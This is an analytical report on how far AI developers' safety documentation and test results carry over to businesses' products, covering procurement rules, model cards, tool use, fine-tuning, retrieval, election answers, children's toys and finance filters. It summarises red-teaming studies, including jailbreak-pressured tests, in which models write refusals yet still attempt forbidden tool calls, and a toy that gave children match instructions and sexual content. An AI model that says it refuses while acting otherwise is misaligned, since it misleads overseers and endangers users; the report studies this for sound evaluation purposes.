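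Departments have applied the rule in different ways. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires staff to do much more than collect documents. They must assess an AI system's likely impact before inviting bids, and the invitation should set minimum levels of accuracy. Before anyone uses the system, it must pass tests for accuracy, bias, security and robustness. As written, the policy is close to what the careful software firm would do, since the department gets the developer's claims and then tests the product itself. The policy doesn't yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run the national laboratories.

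A Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 gives contracting staff template wording for telling vendors which documents to supply, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Staff can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that much of the government uses, also puts duties on the companies that sell to it. Its new AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must use "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors. They must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that significantly weakens a model's guardrails, increases bias or makes its answers less truthful. The government can run its own automated tests, including for safety, and suspend use of the model at any time.

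To show that they comply with the US General Services Administration's AI clause, contractors need signed statements from subcontractors and a record of their due diligence, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. A developer's system card is an obvious document to include in that record, even if no one at the company has learned anything from it.

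Government contractors, and perhaps companies in other regulated industries, are therefore probably the most likely to keep these documents mainly as protection against blame. No one has measured how common this is, and it would be hard to do, because few companies would admit to it and an outsider can't tell whether someone studied a card or only saved it. The closest evidence is two remarks in Gao and colleagues' interviews, both about documents that the interviewees' own companies wrote rather than the developer's. One person said that the company's audits required a written record of decisions such as the choice of model. Another described disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for failures.

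### Open-weight models

A business that downloads an open-weight model has more reason to read its safety documents, because it runs the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. But the public model card may be the only safety information available, because the EU exempts many open-source developers from its documentation requirement.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews what came with the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

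| Document or information | Models out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety fields in the card | 376 | 75.2% |
| Usage policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The first figure is less impressive than it looks. A model card on Hugging Face is a web page that the developer fills in, and the sections on risks are optional. Chae and colleagues found that these sections often contain only general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content. These warnings don't cover how the developer tested the model or when it fails, so a business can't use them to plan its own tests.

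The 21.2% figure for usage policies is low partly because Chae and colleagues left out Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample. They excluded it because neither the models' cards nor their licences mention it. Including it would raise the share to about 40%, but 21.2% is the better figure for judging what businesses read, since a company that read a Qwen model's card and licence in full still wouldn't learn that the policy existed.

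Licences can add to the confusion. About 61% of the models have permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which grant broad rights to use, change and share the model. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence leaves little legal room for a separate list of forbidden uses. A business that reads only the licence could reasonably conclude that it may use the model for any lawful purpose, even when the developer forbids some of those uses on its website.

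Chae and colleagues found that the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how deeply a model's documents covered safety. If businesses chose models for their safety documentation, the better-documented models should be more popular. Chae and colleagues conclude that demand from users doesn't drive the quality of documentation.

That conclusion may be right, but the study is a weak test of it. Chae and colleagues measured depth by counting safety-related keywords, so a page of standard warnings could score higher than a short table of test results. All 500 models were already very popular, so the study couldn't compare them with the many models that hardly anyone downloads. The download figures also don't separate businesses from students, researchers and hobbyists.

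The use of safety terms in model cards varied more with the developer than with popularity. Meta's and Google's cards used more of them, and Qwen's used fewer. This gives a little support to the interviewee who trusted Meta, at least on the amount of documentation.

Qwen is widely used despite its thin documentation, and its models make up almost a fifth of the 500 that Chae and colleagues surveyed. But the survey didn't cover who reads model cards, so it can't show how many businesses open one before they download a model.

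Some federal contractors have to look into where a model comes from. GSA's clause includes requirements on foreign control, which contractors don't have to pass on for "fully open" models, whose code and training data are public, not just their weights. The model card is the natural place to check a model's origins, but it may be incomplete. Developers often train a model partly on another model's outputs, and Chae and colleagues found that cards rarely disclose this in any standard form. A contractor that picks an American model to avoid Chinese ones might not learn that it was trained partly on a Chinese model's outputs.

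## Does a model that passes the developer's safety tests stay safe inside a product?

A model that refuses a harmful request in the developer's tests can still carry it out inside a product, because the product changes the conditions in which the model runs. The same change can leave one model's refusals almost intact and remove most of another's, so a business can't account for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount from the developer's figures.

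### What a published result holds fixed

A published safety score applies to the one set-up the developer chose. A business that builds a product is likely to change at least five parts of that set-up.

| Condition | In a developer's test | In the pharmacy's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None, or the developer's own | The software firm's, with its own rules and tone |
| Tools | None, or ones the developer chose | The stock database, the booking calendar and perhaps patient records |
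| Filters | On or off, as the developer decides | Some mix of the developer's, the host's and the firm's |
| Numerical precision | The developer's choice | The choice of whoever runs the model |
| Conversation length | Often one request, sometimes a scripted conversation | As long as the customer keeps typing, with leaflets added along the way |

Numerical precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number in a calculation. Using fewer bits saves memory and money but adds rounding errors.

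The first row alone can make a large difference, as the gap between the API and claude.ai results in the Fable 5.1 card suggests.

### Refusing in chat, acting through tools

A model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a structured instruction that names a function and its inputs. The product's software then runs the function. A tool call can therefore move money or open a patient's record straight away, whereas a harmful sentence has no effect until someone acts on it.

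*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse them when they can call tools. It gave five models 2,304 prompts each, half of them harmful, about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three matched versions: a chat without tools, a version with tools, and a version with tools and jailbreak-style pressure. Each model thus faced 384 distinct harmful requests.

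The healthcare tools included one that retrieves a patient's record and one that drafts a medication plan. A program checked every call against 20 forbidden actions, such as asking for protected data or leaving a required approval blank. No tool ran, so the results cover only what the models tried to do.

The main measure, conditioned divergence, counts only the requests that a model refused in chat:

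conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to a forbidden action with tools) ÷ (all requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When the model had tools and the requests used ordinary wording, 150 of those 289 (52%) led to a forbidden action.

The table gives the results for all five models under ordinary wording. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from its figures.

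| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden action with tools, if refused in chat | Forbidden action with tools, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |

A refusal in chat is therefore some evidence of safer behaviour with tools, since the third column is lower than the fourth for every model. But it is much better evidence for Llama than for Qwen. A buyer comparing the two on chat refusals would find them equal, although Qwen was more than twice as likely as Llama to act on a request it had refused in chat.

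Command R's low figures are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but all of those calls broke a rule. It used tools on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so a pharmacy might find it safe mainly because it used tools less often.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the chat prompts didn't mention tools, while the other versions told the model to use particular ones. Some of the gap may therefore come from the wording. False alarms explain little of the gap, because the rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs.

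The firm's system prompt can narrow or widen the gap. Adding explicit safety rules cut Gemma's conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% and Llama's from 37% to 11%, but Qwen's was still 39%, down from 63%. A prompt that encouraged tool use raised Mistral's from 25% to 49%.

All five are open-weight models, and they are small or old compared with what frontier developers now sell. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both. It used a different measure, counting runs in which a model refused in writing but also made a forbidden tool call. Most of its scenarios also involved jailbreaks, so the rates are weak evidence of what happens with ordinary customers.

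| Share of runs with no forbidden call | Neutral prompt | Prompt with safety rules | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |

Cartagena and Teixeira found that when the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs but still attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude did this in about 7% of the runs where it refused. Even with safety rules in the prompt, the six models they tested had a combined 219 runs with both a written refusal and an attempted forbidden call.

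Claude's lead comes mostly from avoiding tools. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models did badly, avoiding forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of them. The scoring was strict, though. In most subject areas, any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden, so a model that looked something up and then decided not to go further still failed.

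Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points under the neutral prompt, but it didn't measurably reduce the number of attempts to make those calls. The pharmacy's software firm should therefore enforce its access rules in the patient database rather than rely on the model to follow them.

Training a model to refuse in text sometimes makes its actions safer too. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) studied seven open models with a tool for fetching web pages. In 33.6% of the harmful calls, the model wrote a refusal but made the call anyway. Training models to refuse in plain text reduced unsafe calls in the three cases where the model stayed useful on harmless requests, though some unsafe calls remained.

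They also found that a model can do harm without calling a tool. Mistral-7B rarely fetched the page, but in 64.5% of the cases where it didn't, it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge. A business therefore has to check both the model's tool calls and the text it writes.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Businesses fine-tune models to teach them a house style or a specialised task. This can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless, sometimes in a language that nobody tested.

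Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. They then sent it harmful requests and used an automatic classifier to flag unsafe answers. The share of Korean answers flagged as unsafe rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, with no detectable change in English. The rise was about as large when they left Korean out of the training data. A firm that retested the model only in English would have missed the change in Korean.

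The classifier probably exaggerated the rise. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who didn't know which answers came from the fine-tuned model, each confirmed it had become less safe. But they put the increase at 6 to 10 percentage points, about 40% to 75% of the classifier's figure for the same version of the model. One of the paper's authors, also reading blind, detected no increase. The classifier also flagged more of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmless Korean questions, which suggests it was reacting partly to a change in style.

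Fine-tuning can also leave safety unchanged or improve it. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks. For two of the models, the table shows what share of their answers to harmful prompts a classifier judged harmful.

| Version | Llama-8B | Qwen-4B |
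|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.1% | 27.0% |
| Trained on school maths | 6.9% | 8.5% |
| Trained on science questions with worked answers | 3.6% | 14.2% |
| Trained on multiple-choice science questions | 6.5% | 48.7% |

The 48.7% is misleading because training on multiple-choice questions had taught Qwen to reply with single letters, and the classifier judged many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Safety scores also depended on the test prompts. The Llama model trained on maths looked safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking whether a fine-tuned model's answers still make sense before trusting its safety score.

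Medical fine-tuning, which might appeal to a pharmacy, also has mixed effects on safety. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.6 on a measure of unsafe responses. A medical version called UltraMedical scored 61.2, while another medical version scored 4.8.

By contrast, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which covers models that control a care robot, reports that UltraMedical's safety consistently improved. Other medical models became less safe, and there was no significant benefit overall. The two papers used different tests and may have used different versions of UltraMedical. Either way, a pharmacy shouldn't assume that a "medical" model is safer than a general one.

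### Adding documents

The pharmacy's assistant would probably look up leaflets before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This technique usually makes answers more accurate, and a business might expect well-chosen documents to make them safer too.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five passages from Wikipedia. Eight models became markedly less safe with the passages. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Dangerous passages explain only a little of this, because about 82% of those unsafe answers came with passages that the researchers' classifiers had judged safe. In one case, a model turned a passage about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading the police.

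Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers barely changed, rising from 0.3% to 0.7% when the passages were safe. Gemma-7B also appeared to stay safe, but it used documents poorly and refused 22% of harmless questions.

A later experiment partly qualifies these results. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, asked five open models harmful questions in four conditions:

- with no documents
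- with a document that contained the answer
- with documents on the same topic but without the answer
- with random harmless documents

Every model gave unsafe answers most often when it had a document containing the answer. Qwen-2.5-7B, for instance, correctly answered 16% of the harmful questions without documents and 83% with such a document. When the documents were only on topic, three models gave unsafe answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. The rate rose slightly for a fourth model and more for Qwen. Random documents led to the fewest unsafe answers, so extra text alone doesn't seem to cause the increase.

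The software firm should therefore pay most attention to what its documents contain. A leaflet written for pharmacists might include details that the pharmacy wouldn't want the assistant to give to a customer in distress. But the firm can't rely on removing such details, because An and colleagues often got unsafe answers from safe documents. Neither benchmark covers ordinary questions about whether two medicines are safe to take together.

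### Compressing memory and batching requests

Some changes happen on the servers, where the software firm may not notice them. For example, while a model writes a reply, it keeps a working memory of the conversation, called the key-value cache. The cache takes up a lot of space in long conversations, so whoever runs the model may store it at lower precision.

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) measured how many refusals turned into compliance when eleven models stored their KV cache, the intermediate results they keep for the text so far, at lower precision. With 4 bits per number, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while a standard measure of text quality worsened by only 3%, so a company that monitored only quality would not have noticed the problem.

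Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 kept nearly all their refusals even at 3-bit precision. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90% of its refusals at 4 bits, but its text quality had already collapsed at 6 bits, so an operator would probably have noticed. Less extreme settings can also weaken refusals. With one 8-bit option in vLLM, a popular program for running models, Qwen complied with 30.3% of the requests it had previously refused. A more precise 8-bit format reduced that share to 7.1%.

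These losses are often avoidable. Xu and colleagues developed a check that takes about 35 minutes of computing time and recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals. A firm that runs an open-weight model itself could use the check. A firm that buys access through a host would have to ask what precision the host uses and whether anyone has tested refusals at that setting.

Batching, by contrast, seems to be a minor concern. Servers save money by processing several customers' requests together, which can slightly alter the arithmetic and occasionally the answer. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) first found that batching changed the automatic safety verdict in 0.51% of cases, compared with 0.14% for ordinary questions. A manual review of 63 suspect cases found only 17 real changes in behaviour, which lowered the estimate to about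 0.16%.

In a larger test of 15 models, batching did not generally affect safety more than other abilities. Changes towards refusal outnumbered changes towards compliance by 159 to 81. Kadadekar also found no overall effect from varying the other requests in the batch, although the test could have missed a difference of less than 4.7 percentage points. The models in the manual review were very small and only one person judged the cases, so the exact rate is uncertain. Still, a business with limited time should test compression first.

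### Why testing the parts isn't enough

Most of these experiments change one thing at a time, while a real product changes several at once. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that testing each part separately doesn't test the whole system. Each component alters what the next one receives, and each company usually sees and controls only its own components. Tests of the model leave out most of these components. Tests of the finished application can reveal a bad result but often not its cause, and they may miss problems that appear only when the application connects to other systems.

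Their example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another classifies the case as a crisis. The employee gets a crisis response, and the company ends up with a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress.

Something similar could happen at the pharmacy if the model puts its warning about dangerous drug combinations at the end of its answers and the chat window cuts off replies after 80 words. Both would pass their own tests, since the model gives the warning and the window displays text correctly, but the customer would never see the warning.

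Neumann and Singh present an argument without measurements, so they can't say how often such failures happen. But some of the experiments above produced results that would have been hard to predict from the individual components. Cartagena and Teixeira's prompt encouraging tool use made DeepSeek V3.2 call fewer tools, which raised its share of runs without a forbidden call from 21% to 50%. The compressed Mistral-7B that lost 15.2% of its refusals on single requests lost none in Xu and colleagues' longer conversations, while Qwen lost 75%.

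A developer can't test its model in every possible product. Even with only three options each, the five conditions in the first table produce 243 combinations, not counting different languages or sets of documents. The developer's tests can still give a rough upper limit on what a model can do. If a model can't help design a weapon even after the developer has removed its refusals, a badly written system prompt won't give it that ability.

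This is a good reason to value developers' tests of dangerous capabilities, but the limit applies only to the model on its own. Documents, tools and further training can all add abilities, as Qwen's jump from 16% to 83% shows.

Developers' safety scores can also help a business draw up a shortlist of models. An and colleagues found that the models that were safest without documents were mostly the safest with them. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment, however, Qwen was the third safest of five models without documents and the least safe when given a document containing the answer. A business that chooses a model by its published scores still has to measure the failure rate in its own product.

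### Testing the application

Singapore's Government Technology Agency tests the finished application. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agency did this for two public chatbots before launch.

The agency first listed the risks that mattered to a government: offensive or otherwise undesirable content, unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and law, and political statements that could make the public service look biased. Teams skip tests that don't suit their product. For instance, a chatbot that teaches biology doesn't have to avoid medical subjects.

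The testers then wrote 1,600 basic prompts and applied common attack techniques to them, which produced another 33,600. They sent prompts to the whole application, with its system prompt, documents and filters in place, and examined only its responses. They used another language model to judge whether the chatbot had refused. Goh and colleagues advise checking such a model's judgments against those of human reviewers.

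The safety score is the number of safe responses divided by the number of prompts. There is no universal pass mark, so Goh and colleagues suggest using the first result as a baseline and reading the failures to decide which are tolerable. A low score may be acceptable if, for example, only logged-in staff can use the product. A perfect score doesn't prove the product is safe, because even if none of 1,600 independent prompts produced a failure, the true failure rate on similar prompts could be as high as about 0.2%. Goh and colleagues don't publish the two chatbots' scores, but they report that the tests found problems early enough for the teams to fix them.

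The pharmacy's software firm could use much the same method, with two changes. The agency's tests often treat a refusal as a safe response, so an assistant that refused every question about medicines could get full marks. The firm would need to include ordinary questions and have a pharmacist check the answers. The pilot judged only the text of the replies, so an assistant that wrote a refusal while opening a patient's record would pass. The firm should therefore log every tool call and check it against fixed rules, as the two studies of forbidden actions did.

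Running such tests needn't cost much. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 in API fees for nearly 17,500 runs. The larger expense would be staff time to write realistic prompts and rules, and to repeat the tests whenever the firm changes the product or the developer updates the model.

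## What goes wrong when the users or the sector differ from those the developer had in mind?

Whether an answer is harmful often depends on who gets it. A model should tell an adult how to light a match, and one that refused would look overcautious in a developer's tests. But it should respond differently if a five-year-old asks the same question.

*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that safety research on chatbots tends to assume an adult typing in English in a Western setting. A business that serves children, Spanish speakers or the clients of a regulated firm can therefore get bad results even from a model it hasn't altered.

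### A talking bear

Kumma is a $99 plush bear with a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. Its maker, FoloToy of Singapore, ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Futurism. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested it and three other AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group.

Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a match. Combs (2025) reported that it also discussed sexually explicit subjects in depth in conversations lasting more than ten minutes. The testers raised the first sexual subject, but the bear quickly escalated and brought up new ones, according to a passage of their report quoted by AFP. Long conversations led by adult researchers can't show how often a child would hear sexual content from the bear. The match instructions are more worrying in that respect, because a curious child could easily ask for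 them.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after the report came out. It told Fox Business that its policies ban any use that exploits, endangers or sexualises people under 18, and that "these rules apply to every developer using our API". It also said it monitors and enforces them. FoloToy said it was halting sales of all its products and starting a safety audit.

OpenAI's disclosures about children mostly concerned its own app, but FoloToy was buying the model through the API. According to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "intended for people 13 and up" and has a version for under-18s that treats sensitive topics differently. The rule that OpenAI cited bans harming minors but does not ban toys as such, and OpenAI was itself entering a partnership with the toymaker Mattel. A small toymaker could reasonably have concluded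 that toys were allowed.

We can only infer FoloToy's assumptions from what it sold. It seems to have expected GPT-4o's refusals, plus whatever instructions it added, to be enough for a child. But those refusals came from a product for teenagers and adults.

Outside testers exposed the problem. OpenAI may have been monitoring FoloToy's traffic, but a question about matches looks innocent without evidence that a child is asking. The bear's system prompt, which also passed through OpenAI's servers, may well have provided that evidence.

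It is still unclear which model FoloToy's bear, Kumma, uses. AFP soon found it on sale again, and FoloToy's website listed a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Before the end of November 2025, Futurism found that owners could also choose two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1. In December PIRG reported that Kumma no longer taught children to light matches or discussed kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. But the model had probably changed as well, so the retest can't show whether FoloToy's new guardrails caused the improvement.

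PIRG looked again in March 2026 and couldn't establish whether or how FoloToy had regained access. FoloToy might have been wrong about which model it was using, opened an account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Futurism reported that OpenAI wouldn't clarify. That month two US senators urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate how toy companies market AI toys, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026), from Senator Duckworth's office.

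Kumma was the worst of the four toys, but even a toymaker that adds protections for children can't assume they work. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, tested other AI toys that had such protections and judged 27% of their outputs unsuitable for children.

### Safeguards that stay in the developer's app

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers took common voter questions from Google's search suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers. They found that 13.9% of an October sample of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline (Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing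 Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). About a third of Claude's answers had such errors, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

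Anthropic's reply is a reasonable defence of its app, but businesses that build on Claude should read it as a warning, because they buy the developer interface.

A careful reader could have worked this out beforehand. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes several protections and links two of them specifically to Claude.ai. The last column below follows from how an API works.

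| Safeguard | On Claude.ai | In a product built on the API |
|---|---|---|
| Training to treat political views even-handedly | Part of the model | Part of the model |
| Instructions on political neutrality | In Anthropic's system prompt | Absent unless the business writes its own |
| Banner linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter guide | Appears when users ask about registration, polling places, dates or ballots | Absent unless the business builds one |
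| Web search for recent information | Works when enabled | Works if the business enables it or supplies its own |
| Detection of deliberate misuse | Automated classifiers and a team of investigators | Depends partly on the host and the contract |

The banner is part of Anthropic's web page and the neutrality instructions are part of its system prompt, so neither comes with the API. An app can also ask users their age at sign-up, whereas the API normally identifies only the business's account.

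There are good reasons for this arrangement. A law firm's contract tool does not need a voting banner, and businesses pay for API access partly because they want to write their own instructions. But a business that tries out Claude.ai and then builds on the API may not realise that it tested a different product.

The missing safeguards probably don't explain most of the errors, though. If the web results were comparable, Claude made similar mistakes with the safeguards on. The banner appears alongside the answers, so it wouldn't have corrected them, but it could still help a voter by showing a link to the right deadline next to the wrong one.

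In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models about voting in ten US states in June 2026, with web search on. They used APIs for every model except Meta's, and they warn that an API may lack the app's system prompts, filters and election safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of ordinary voter questions in English, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models ran outside their developers' apps, so the lack of an app can't easily explain the gap of 25 percentage points between them.

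Anthropic had published a much higher election score for the same model, Sonnet 4.6, which responded appropriately to 99.8% of 600 prompts in the company's own test. Half the prompts were harmful requests that the model should decline, such as writing election misinformation, and half were legitimate requests that it should help with, such as drafting campaign material. Anthropic also reported that the model searched the web for 95% of questions about the midterms, but did not report how often it then gave the right answer.

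The 99.8% figure meant that Sonnet 4.6 nearly always followed Anthropic's election policy, but a local newspaper that built a voter guide on the model might have taken it to mean that the model was reliable on elections. The 64% is closer to what the newspaper needed. It is a harsh measure, though, because an answer could lose its mark by leaving out a step that a voter needed, and de la Fuente and colleagues chose the states partly because their rules had changed recently. They also asked each question only once.

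The newspaper couldn't learn much about its readers from Anthropic either. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations and found that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations. That figure is for Claude.ai, where people mostly talk about other things. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds that users were much more likely to want help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures, which are what readers would ask a local voter guide about.

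### The same questions in Spanish

When De la Fuente and colleagues put the same questions to the six models in Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%, and the share of outdated or inaccurate ones rose from 12% to 18%. Often the main point was right but the answer left out an exception or a deadline.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Accurate and complete in Spanish |
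|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

Every model did worse in Spanish than in English, but the choice of model mattered more than the language. GPT-5.5 did better in Spanish than four of the other five models did in English.

When a question contained a false claim about, say, voting machines, the models refuted it about as often in Spanish as in English. A developer that tested only for this kind of failure would conclude that its model was equally safe in both languages. Anthropic's test of harmful requests for Claude Fable 5.1 covered seven languages, but a good score on such a test wouldn't rule out a drop in accuracy. California's SB 53 doesn't help much, since it requires developers to list the languages a model supports but not to report how well it works in each.

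Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that when voting questions were asked in Spanish, 32% of attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. They tried only four questions, in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were pages in Spanish, so a reader who doesn't know English has little way to check the answers.

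Spanish is one of the world's most widely written languages, so models have plenty of it to learn from. De la Fuente and colleagues expect similar gaps in other languages, though they didn't test any. A business can check for such gaps fairly cheaply by having a fluent speaker compare the product's answers with the official rules.

### What a bank's chatbot mustn't say

Gehrmann and colleagues at Bloomberg, the financial data company, studied financial services, where the law restricts what firms may say. A US broker that makes a recommendation to an ordinary investor must act in that client's best interest, and investment advisers owe their clients a stricter duty. "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a fund that tracks the US stock market, is harmless by most general standards, but a firm could break the rules if its chatbot answered it.

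The researchers listed the risks that matter in investment and trading. Most safety tests cover some of these, such as offensive language, but not others, such as leaking confidential information about a deal, suggesting a trade that amounts to market manipulation, or recommending a particular broker.

They then checked whether ready-made filters would catch these problems. These filters are separate AI models that read a question or an answer and flag it as unsafe. In four exercises, people with backgrounds in finance, security and AI engineering tried to make Bloomberg's question-answering systems misbehave. The exercises produced 10,400 questions. At least three trained annotators labelled each example, and 5,898 of the questions were unsafe by the finance list.

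The researchers ran each filter with its default instructions and again with the finance categories added. They also tried 649 ordinary business questions, which no filter should flag.

| Filter | Unsafe questions caught by default | Caught with finance categories added | Ordinary questions wrongly flagged with finance categories added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 5.2% |
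| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 32.8% |

By default, the best filter missed nearly four in five unsafe questions. Giving the filters descriptions of the finance risks helped little, except with ShieldGemma, which then also blocked a third of the ordinary questions. The filters did even worse on the systems' answers, catching 1% to 12% of the unsafe ones by default.

This was hard to predict from the developers' published scores. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.94 out of 1 on its developer's test. The score combines how many unsafe items a filter catches with how often its flags are right. The filter scored 0.34 on Bloomberg's examples of violence, weapons, drugs and self-harm, all of which it was built to catch.

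General categories can also flag legitimate questions. An analyst might ask whether a company has used child labour. Many general safety lists would treat that as a dangerous subject, but it is a normal part of researching an investment.

Safety benchmarks and sector rules can also treat disclaimers differently. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes a widely used safety benchmark, counts specialised advice as acceptable if the model adds a disclaimer. A model could therefore get full marks for telling someone to buy a share and consult a professional, even though a broker that gave the same answer might have broken the rules brokers must follow.

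The study tested add-on filters, all older than today's models, rather than the models' own refusals, so it doesn't show how often a frontier model would give unlawful financial advice. The largest category was jailbreak attempts, for which Llama Guard's developer offers a separate tool. Some of the "unsafe" questions were just off-topic, and nobody should expect a general filter to block those. Even so, with default instructions, the best of the four filters caught only 32% of the 930 questions about what to buy or whom to trade with, and the other three caught 5% or less. Adding the finance categories raised ShieldGemma's share to 73%, but that version also blocked a third of the ordinary questions.

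The business found the gap itself because it wrote down its own rules and tested against them. The pharmacy's software firm could do the same with a pharmacist's list of things staff may not tell customers.

### What usage policies leave to the customer

Developers can reply that their usage policies already make the customer responsible for these problems. OpenAI said this about FoloToy's bear, and Anthropic requires businesses that serve minors to add safeguards. This division of work is sensible in principle, because FoloToy knew that children would use its toy, and Bloomberg knows far more about securities law than a developer does.

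But the policies can only work that way if they give the customer usable instructions. OpenAI's rule against endangering minors is right, but it doesn't specify which subjects a toy for a four-year-old should avoid, or how many conversations the toy's maker should test before selling it.

Google's rule is clearer. It bars organisations from using Google's AI products in any service that is "directed towards or is likely to be accessed by" people under 18, according to NBC News. A toymaker that reads this knows to choose another model. But the rule, taken literally, would also exclude the pharmacy, since teenagers use pharmacy websites.

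Anthropic forbids using Claude to spread misleading information about how to vote. This rule is clearly meant for people who set out to deceive. The newspaper with the voter guide does not intend to deceive anyone, but a third of its answers might be incomplete or wrong, and Anthropic's summary of the policy does not include a limit on errors.

OpenAI's rules on campaigning are even harder to follow. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) points out that OpenAI's formal policy bans any use for political campaigning, while its election statement prohibits campaign messaging at scale and suggests that other campaign uses may be allowed. A firm that sells software to candidates can't tell from these two documents whether it may help them draft speeches.

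A clear rule also achieves little if the developer doesn't check who is signing up. PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini despite the ban, and more than 20 whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models. Its researchers also built teddy-bear chatbots in about 15 minutes. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, the major developers asked for little more than an email address and a credit card.

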